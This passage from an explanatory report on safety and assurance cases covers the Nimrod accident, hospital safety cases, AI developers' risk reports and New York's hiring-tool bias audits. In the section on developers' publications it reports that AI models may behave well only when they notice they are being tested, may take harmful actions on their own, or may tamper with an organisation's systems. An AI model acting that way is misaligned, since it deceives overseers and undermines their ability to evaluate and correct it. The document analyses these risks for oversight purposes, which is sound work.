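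An assurance case can combine both kinds of criterion by dividing the top claim into two supporting claims. For example, a warehouse robot may have to recognise when a person is signalling it to go first, and the dangerous error is to detect a signal that nobody gave. The first claim is that this error happens in at most one of N cases, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

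Neither claim is enough on its own. Software that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build and still be too dangerous for a car. A robot may meet its target even though a cheap extra sensor would halve the remaining risk. The target is a fixed minimum, and ALARP requires more as technology improves.

The two claims also need different evidence. The choice of training method and the search for the model's weaknesses support the ALARP claim. Developers can rarely say in advance how much of this work is enough, but they can record how much each round improves the model and stop when the gains level off. Only tests on fresh data support the numerical claim, because a model may do well on data used to improve it. Both claims depend on a clear specification and on checking that conditions still match it once the robot is in use.

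The numerical claim can require a lot of testing. If a robot makes no errors in n independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1/N when (1 − 1/N)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which requires n to be at least about 3N. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without an error, or about 92,000 for 99.99% confidence.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use this kind of target for robots, including underwater vehicles. They start with a limit for the whole vehicle, suggesting that it should be at least as safe as humans or systems without AI. From that limit they work out what each component must achieve. They concede that there is no settled way yet to set such targets.

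Their measure is the chance of a wrong classification on an input drawn at random from actual use, so it depends on where the vehicle goes. As an invented example, suppose the vehicle misclassifies 0.1% of objects in clear water and 5% in murky water. If a tenth of its work is in murky water, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If that share rises to 30%, the rate rises to 1.57%, although the software is the same.

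This method is hard to transfer to the misuse of frontier models, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in ten million gets a model to help with a cyberattack, an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit. They argue that attaching one to current test results would suggest rigour that doesn't exist, and they leave others to decide what risk is acceptable given a model's benefits.

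Developers' own rules tend to resemble the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", but without a numerical limit on risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also meet this standard during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

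### What developers have published

Such a framework is a policy, not a safety case, because it sets rules for all of a company's models and contains no argument that a particular model is safe. The same is true of the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit new laws. Developers also publish system cards, which report a model's test results at release. These results can be evidence for a safety case, but they don't explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

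In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines on safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Two of their colleagues reviewed the argument, as did METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

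Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how far the form has developed. Its section on misalignment, which concerns models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which is an inability argument. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The cyber template also requires the developer to justify its list of dangers, because a case can address every listed danger and still miss one that nobody thought of.

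The third claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the argument depends on all four together.

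Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and each of the four lines of evidence cuts them to a third. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1%. But if they overlap so much that they count as only two independent lines, the odds are 1 to 9, or 10%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would be a defeater for several lines of evidence at once, because earlier models could also have misled researchers by behaving well only when they noticed a test.

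Anthropic states such limitations next to its claims, which the CemrgApp team mostly did not do in its diagram. But a report that appears every few months is not quite a traditional safety case. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service. The August report, by contrast, covered models as they stood on 15 July.

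According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Even excellent test results for a filter can't support a claim about users for whom it is switched off. A case about safeguards therefore needs evidence of where they are running as well as how well they work.

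### Who checks the argument?

METR has been the main outside reviewer of these reports, and its criticisms have become more substantial. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR (2026) doubted some survey evidence in the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates research, because its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. This objection is a defeater for a case that treats full automation as the point where the risk begins.

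For the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Competent readers of the same evidence can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two reports. It may have had good reasons, but a company that sets and edits its own criteria gives readers less protection than a group that agrees on criteria before seeing the results, as Hauer and colleagues wanted.

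The reviewers' independence varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. For the later review of automated research, METR saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In August, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so.

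A reviewer who starts from a developer's argument may also miss what the developer left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is instead an outside assessment, so METR could choose the questions. It covers a pilot study of risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study still depended on the companies' willingness to take part.

### What a risk threshold settles

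If everyone accepted a limit of one catastrophe in a million years of a model's use, that would resolve more disagreement than a limit on a fairness gap does. People broadly agree that fewer deaths are better, so a developer that keeps the risk below the limit has not made the model less safe by some other definition of safety. But closing one fairness gap between groups can open another, and people who care about different gaps will judge the same change differently.

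But the limit would not account for who bears the risk. A danger that falls entirely on one region counts the same in the total as one spread over the world, so the York researchers' questions about distribution would remain. The limit would also leave open which harms count as a catastrophe and how to combine risks from cyberattacks, weapons and misaligned models. Goemans and colleagues point out that several risks may each be acceptable while their total is not.

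Safety aims can conflict, too. A model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them but also helps attackers exploit them. Restricting the model to a few trusted organisations may protect the public from attacks but leave a small hospital unable to check its own systems. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. Any such decision requires judging whose protection matters most, much like the choice of a fairness measure.

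Safety claims are also harder to check against experience. An employer can compare shortlisting rates after a few thousand applications, but a developer whose models have caused no catastrophe in three years can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the average rate is below about one a year, even if conditions stayed the same. To argue that the rate is lower, the developer has to rely on proxy tasks, expert opinion and arguments about how models work. Calling the risk "very low" is then a judgement that other experts may not share.

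In the UK, where the safety case began, nobody with public authority has yet settled what level of AI risk is acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed gaps in the country's approach to AI, including the definition of harms and acceptable risks, independent verification of safety claims, and the power to stop a dangerous system.

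## Hospitals and the Nimrod aircraft: does writing a safety case help?

Other industries used safety cases for decades before AI developers did, with mixed results. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which was completed about 18 months before the aircraft exploded. A study of nine British hospitals shows in more detail how people write safety cases and what they gain from them.

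### What the Nimrod safety case missed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, in a compartment without a fire suppression system. Engineers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, added more hot ducting in about 1979 and installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

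The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, the safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts, and a team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

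Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The fire hazard from the hot pipe, H73, was both open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later classed it as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE Systems' work without having read any of its reports.

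Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Nobody had examined this warrant, and it was weak. Even 30 years without a fire of this kind would show, with 95% confidence, only that such fires happen less than about once in ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when BAE Systems handed over its work, and that long without a fire would put the limit at about one in five years. The RAF had also been flying the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s.

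Haddon-Cave concluded that careful authors would have dealt with the fire risk and prevented the accident. He blamed the authors more than the method, and the details support that view. Hazard H73 was already listed, so a longer list would not have saved the aircraft. Someone needed to assess the hazard properly and refuse to approve the safety case until the ministry had dealt with it.

In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases invaluable, but he wanted them to be short and easy to understand. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. He proposed the name "risk case" and agreed with two York researchers that writers should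 argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". For a hiring tool, the team would list the differences it had found between groups and explain how it keeps each one within an agreed limit. That wording makes unfinished work harder to hide, though a team could still call every difference tolerable. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses the Nimrod as a warning.

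### Safety cases in nine hospitals

Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied Safer Clinical Systems, a programme that ran at nine hospital sites between 2011 and 2016. Hospital teams wrote safety cases for clinical pathways (the steps in a patient's care), such as prescribing medicines to people who have just arrived. Each team mapped its pathway, looked for hazards and introduced ways to control them. It then had to state how safe the pathway was and why readers should believe this. The main readers were each hospital's own senior leaders, since no regulator had asked for the cases.

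The researchers conducted 143 interviews, observed for more than 850 hours and analysed 13 safety cases. There should have been 14, but one site struggled with the programme and never produced its case.

Most participants came to value the approach. Mapping a pathway showed them hazards they had not noticed, and one person with years of experience at a hospital was surprised by what colleagues actually did. Some teams used their cases to get attention and money. One team told its hospital's board outright that its processes were unsafe.

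The work took a lot of time and required skills that few clinicians have. The documents varied widely in quality, in length (from 14 to 360 pages) and in the number of hazards (from 5 to 99). The teams were much better at describing hazards than at showing that they had controlled them. None could make an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether it had reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. Some only listed what they had done, and others claimed improvements that statistical analysis did not always support.

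Even a hospital's board could not control some hazards, such as staff shortages and incompatible computer systems. Senior leaders also worried that, because they have a legal duty to act on risks they know about, a safety case could draw money towards one pathway while worse problems elsewhere went unexamined. A hospital that wrote a fairness case for only one of its ten AI tools could likewise close a small gap in that tool and miss a larger one in another.

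The hospital teams were much more open about failure than BAE Systems was in the Nimrod safety case. One team reported 99 ways in which its pathway could fail and called for a radical redesign. The difference may come from what each stood to gain. BAE Systems wanted its customer to accept the work as complete, whereas a hospital team might get more staff by showing that its pathway was dangerous. That gives the team some reason to exaggerate, so readers of its safety case also need to be careful, but those readers are less likely to overlook a serious hazard.

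Liberati and colleagues could not determine whether the safety cases made patients safer, partly because the data on care and its results were poor. They also could not tell what would happen if a regulator had the power to reject a case. Sujan and Habli, who had both been on the programme's team, nevertheless write in *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2023) that safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety practice. They note that the National Health Service in England has required safety cases from manufacturers of health information technology since 2013.

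### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the method itself. In the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always find a case for a system's safety, whether or not it is safe. People who set out to prove safety will focus on the evidence that supports it, which is an example of confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

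The same bias could easily affect a fairness case. A team that calculates 20 fairness measures and reports only the three its tool passes misleads its readers without writing anything false. Agreeing on the measures in advance, as Hauer and colleagues propose, prevents this kind of selection, but the team could still look harder for errors in bad results than in good ones.

Leveson (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, an email discussion, recommends a required process instead of a safety case, so that engineers don't choose what to show the regulator. This would help prevent selective reporting, but people following a process still have to make judgements, and they may ignore the process. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's team had failed to follow its own safety management plan for the Nimrod.

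Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore safety regime as a regulator, accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that confirmation bias is a problem. But he argues that this is why Britain and Australia rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He also disputes the statement in Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Leveson gave no source for this, and Wilkinson finds no support for it in the published data from the North Sea.

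They agree that there have been few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in an industry. Wilkinson cites a review by the consultancy Vectra, which found that writing a safety case was sometimes the first time a company had examined its operations so systematically. That is a benefit, but the review collected opinions about safety cases and did not measure their effect on accidents.

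Independent challenge also fails if the challenger doesn't do the job. The Nimrod's independent adviser had not read the reports it approved. According to another message in *The Next Accident Awaits*, reviewers have the same confirmation bias as authors. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case entirely free of this bias.

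A more modest aim is to make sure somebody argues the other side. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts Leveson's concern and recommends that a good case also examine why the system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to look vigorously for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and to record how they resolved each one. A reviewer can then check whether the developers took a doubt seriously, which is easier than guessing what they might have ignored.

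### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have developed ways to calculate how much to trust an assurance case's top claim, using ratings of the evidence below it. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of these techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example and then changed the example to see whether the results remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine techniques and had no suitable example for the other three.

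One test concerns a system with 21 hazards. The top claim is that its engineers have eliminated each hazard or made it unlikely enough. An analyst rates from 0 to 1 how sufficient each piece of evidence is, and the technique combines the ratings.

| Version of the argument | Score for the top claim |
|---|---|
| Original evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| Evidence for one hazard collapses, from 0.8 to 0.05 | 0.765 |
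| Same evidence as in the second row, but the analyst counts 19 of the other hazards as one | 0.079 |

The score barely changes when the evidence for one hazard collapses, although that hazard could cause an accident by itself. It then falls by about 90% when the analyst groups the hazards differently, although the system is unchanged. In another technique, if confidence that the list of hazards was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety would fall only from 90% to 86%.

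The first problem could affect a fairness case that uses a simple average. Suppose a team rates its evidence of fair treatment at 0.8 for each of 19 groups and 0.05 for a twentieth. The average is 0.76, so the case looks strong. If the team combines the first 19 groups into "everyone else", the average falls to 0.43. A member of the twentieth group most needs to know that the team has almost no evidence that the tool treats that group fairly, and cannot learn this from either average.

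Few of the techniques had any empirical support. One team had compared its formula with the judgements of 31 master's students, and another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinions. Graydon and Holloway argue that nobody should rely on these techniques to approve a critical system without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy, though they do not say that the underlying probability theories are wrong. Techniques developed since 2016 may be better, but they should meet the same standard.

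Bloomfield and Rushby propose calculating probabilities only for cases that reviewers already consider sound. The team in the example with 21 hazards would have to repair the argument about the hazard whose evidence had collapsed before calculating a number. It would then use the number mainly to assess the remaining doubts or to decide how much effort a less critical system deserves. This prevents good evidence about one hazard from hiding bad evidence about another. But the team would still need reliable ratings for the formula, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them.

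### A defeater that overturns a fairness claim

The top claim for the hospital triage tool discussed earlier is that the share of deteriorating patients it catches differs by no more than five percentage points between ethnic groups. In the hospital's records, 1,000 patients from each of two groups deteriorated, and the tool had flagged 800 in each group. The team concludes that the tool catches 80% of deteriorating patients in both groups.

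Then a nurse points out that staff usually send unflagged patients home. If these patients get worse, those in group A tend to come back, but many in group B live closer to another hospital and go there instead. Their deterioration never appears in the first hospital's records, so the test data leaves out the tool's mistakes on these patients. The team contacts the other hospital and finds the missing patients.

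| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, according to the hospital's records | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the tool | 800 | 800 |
| Apparent share caught | 80% | 80% |
| Also deteriorated after going home, none of them flagged | 50 | 400 |
| True share caught | 800/1,050 = 76% | 800/1,400 = 57% |

The gap is 19 percentage points, so the claim is false. The original table contained no errors, but it failed as evidence because the team had assumed the hospital's records were equally complete for both groups. More test results from the same records would only have made the team more confident in the wrong answer.

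The team can also work out how large the problem has to be before it matters. With 50 missing patients in group A, the gap exceeds five points once group B has 124 missing patients. If the other hospital treats thousands of group B patients a year, the nurse's doubt deserves investigation. If it treats 20, the team can record the doubt and set it aside, citing this calculation.

Once the claim has failed, the team would do better to collect complete records for both groups, retrain the tool and test it again than to narrow the claim to patients who stay in hospital. The narrower claim could well be true, but it would leave out the patients whom the tool had harmed.

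### Defeater Cards and language models

Teams often record doubts like the nurse's badly, or not at all. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for them. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for good records, organised under six questions. Their example is a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The invented card below applies the questions to the triage tool.

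| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the defeater, and how did it come up? | The records omit patients who deteriorate and go to another hospital; a nurse mentioned it in a review meeting |
| When? | Before launch, during tests of version 2 |
| Who raised and examined it? | An emergency nurse and a data analyst |
| Why does it matter? | The missing patients are ones the tool failed to flag, so the results may be too good for one group |
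| Where does it apply? | Patients with low scores whom staff send home |
| How will the team deal with it? | Request the other hospital's records every three months; some patients will remain impossible to trace |

Gohar and colleagues want teams to keep rejected defeaters too, with the reasons for rejecting them. This is useful when conditions change. The team that set aside a doubt because the other hospital treated only 20 patients would need to reconsider that doubt if the hospital doubled in size.

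They tried the cards in two case studies and have left broader tests, including studies with users, for later. The Nimrod's records listed hazard H73, but the entry stayed open while one organisation after another approved the safety case. The broader tests should therefore examine whether anyone has the authority to delay a release because of a card, since a card will make little difference otherwise.

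Language models can also look for defeaters. Gohar and colleagues cite research in which models suggest doubts and people check them, although this research covers the first version of a case more than later audits. Testers can estimate how many serious doubts a model has missed by planting known flaws in the case. Suppose a model finds six of ten planted flaws and 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the case probably had about 20 real flaws, and the model missed about eight of them.

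Testers also have to count the useless suggestions. If the model produces 200 and each takes a person 15 minutes to dismiss, dismissing them all takes 50 hours. Models will probably be best at finding doubts that are common in published cases. They will probably miss doubts that depend on local facts, such as patients from one part of town going to a different hospital, unless somebody has included those facts in the input.

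### Ethics-washing and public reason

A company can also write an assurance case mainly for show. Critics call it ethics-washing when an organisation adopts the language or procedures of ethics to look responsible without changing what it does. Assurance cases are well suited to this because long documents and large diagrams look impressive. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams yards long, and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". He also describes consultants who made safety cases longer to justify their invoices.

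Burr and Leslie think the participation they call for also helps to overcome this concern. They want people inside and outside the organisation to examine a case's evidence and assumptions. This makes a sham case harder to produce, because the company has to answer questions it did not choose. But it can also stage a consultation and ignore the results.

Open scrutiny also needs a standard for judging the reasons a company gives. One candidate is public reason, an idea associated especially with John Rawls. Roughly, people who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons those others could accept as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Rawls was concerned with basic political questions, so applying the idea to a company's software extends it. The idea suits fairness cases because people who disagree about fairness still have to live with the same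 system.

The triage team's reason for equalising the rates of caught cases is that a missed case usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. Patients in any group can consider and challenge that reason. "Our contract with the hospital specifies this measure" may be true, but it gives a patient no reason to accept the result. If the team said only "Our experts chose it", the patient would have to trust the experts without knowing what convinced them. Public reason requires the team to defend its choice in terms the others could accept, but it doesn't require everyone to agree with the choice.

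Outsiders can't assess an argument that is kept secret. Graydon and Holloway note that safety arguments are generally confidential, and the Austrian trial with rotable could not publish its individual claims either. Secrecy is often justified, for example to protect patients' privacy or to keep applicants from learning to manipulate a hiring tool. A company could still publish its claims, thresholds and warrants, keep the data private, and let an independent reviewer check the evidence. The public would then have to trust the reviewer, which gives less assurance than seeing the evidence but much more than trusting the company alone.

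Publishing a safety case may also make its writers less honest. The hospital teams wrote for their own leaders, some of whom were nervous about what the media would do with a safety case. A team that listed 99 possible failures might have listed fewer if it had expected newspapers to report them. One solution is to keep a frank internal record of defeaters, show all of it to the reviewer, and publish every defeater that remains unresolved.

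### Has anyone measured the effect of fairness cases?

None of the fairness cases described so far, in hiring, medicine or finance, came with a measurement of whether people were treated more fairly as a result. The teams reported that the method helped them to think, plan or find gaps, as the hospital teams said of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* (2020) that it is also unknown whether most safety activities work and are worth the cost. The lack of measurements is a good reason not to present fairness cases as a proven remedy, though it is not evidence that they fail.

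Testing directly whether writing a fairness case helps would require many teams. Suppose the gap in error rates between groups averages 10 percentage points for teams that write no fairness case, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that writing one reduces the average to 8. Researchers would need about 100 teams with a fairness case and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

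A smaller experiment could test whether writing a fairness case helps people notice problems. Researchers could give every team the same tool with the same hidden flaw, such as the missing hospital records, and ask half of them to write a case. About 25 teams in each half would be enough to detect a difference if 70% of the teams writing a case found the flaw and 30% of the others did. The other teams should spend the same amount of time examining the tool in some other way. Otherwise, the teams writing a case might find the flaw more often only because they looked for longer.

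## New York's bias audit and the case for using several methods

An assurance case lets its authors choose their claims and evidence, which is why Leveson prefers a required process. New York City has had one for hiring software since 2023. Its Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit, which examines a system's inputs or outputs for unfair differences between groups. The city's rules prescribe the calculation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits for commercial algorithmic systems.

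### Who needs an audit

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for a job or a promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the job must be based at least part of the time at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to one. The tool's vendor may commission the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens. The auditor can't work for either company, have a direct financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it.

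The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A company that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight could therefore conclude that it needs no audit. The law also excludes software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, so an audit would not detect invitations that went mostly to men.

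### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and compares it with the highest rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 1,000 women (18%), the impact ratio for women is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. Including the combinations is a strength of the law, since separate figures for sex and ethnicity can hide a disparity that affects a particular combination.

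US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt even this rule, and the city's guidance says employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. So the auditor produces evidence but has no acceptance criterion to compare it with and no top claim for it to support. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 can satisfy Local Law 144 by publishing the number and notifying applicants.

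### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio is a version of statistical parity, so it does not account for who was qualified. A tool could achieve a ratio of 1 by selecting the best men and picking the same share of women at random. The ratio also makes some gaps look small. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

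Many tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of women and 16% of men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

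An applicant may also face several tools in a row. If a CV filter and a video assessment each have a ratio of 0.85 for the same group, both are above four-fifths, but the ratio for passing both is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that, for similar reasons, warns against auditing hiring tools in isolation.

Employers can pool their data, which can hide one employer's bad results. For example, ten employers might use the same tool, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine select 30% of both groups, and the tenth selects 30% of the men and 18% of the women. Together they select 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,880 of 10,000 women, a ratio of 0.96. All ten can publish that figure, since the city lets an employer rely on pooled data if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

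Missing information about applicants is probably the most serious gap. Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues work out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between these limits:

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

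Suppose the tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio would be 0.93. If all 500 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 280/1,500, or 19%, and the ratio would be 0.62. If all 500 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.73. Both extremes are unlikely, but readers cannot tell from the published ratio how wide the range is.

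The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could mean omitting a group of 1,900 people from a pool of 100,000 applicants. The law requires no figures for age, disability or pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on all three grounds.

### Few audits and little checking

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. This does not prove that the rest broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tools are covered and outsiders can't see how it decided. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

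The published audits may be skewed toward good results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports the researchers' view that employers are more likely to post good results, and that lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The penalties make this plausible. DLA Piper puts them at up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a full year. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is about $5,500, which is little compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

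Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain many ratios. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. All the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by ethnicity, or by ethnicity and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

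Missing data weakens the reassuring results. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate limits could be below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

The city lets employers with too few real records use "test data", and requires only an explanation of its source. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would make any tool look fair. Another auditor awarded "passes", including to tools for which most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

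Official checks have been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but the Washington Legal Foundation was still writing about gaps in enforcement in August 2026.

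This may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and analytics. Algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Stricter enforcement would make more audits public but would not make the impact ratio a better measure of fairness.

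### Seven methods and what each can establish

The bias audit is one of several established assurance methods. Burr and colleagues describe seven of them in a summary written with a British government unit and recommend combining them. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

| Method | What it can establish | Possible evidence for a hiring tool | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Which dangers the team looked for and found | A list of hazards, such as marking down career breaks | Hazards nobody thought of |
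| Impact assessment | Likely wider effects, for instance on equality, human rights or data protection | A forecast that a video test will put off older applicants | Whether the forecast is right |
| Bias audit | How data or outcomes differ between groups | Impact ratios by sex and ethnicity | Why the gap exists and whether it is justified |
| Compliance audit | Whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law | Records showing that applicants received notice | Whether the rules are good enough |
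| Conformity assessment | Whether a product meets set requirements before it goes on the market | A file on the training data, accuracy and instructions | How each employer will use it |
| Performance testing | How well the system works in chosen conditions | Wrongful-rejection rates on new applications | Conditions nobody tested |
| Formal verification | Whether the system has a precisely defined property, often by mathematical proof | A proof that changing the gender field never changes a score | Everything outside that definition |

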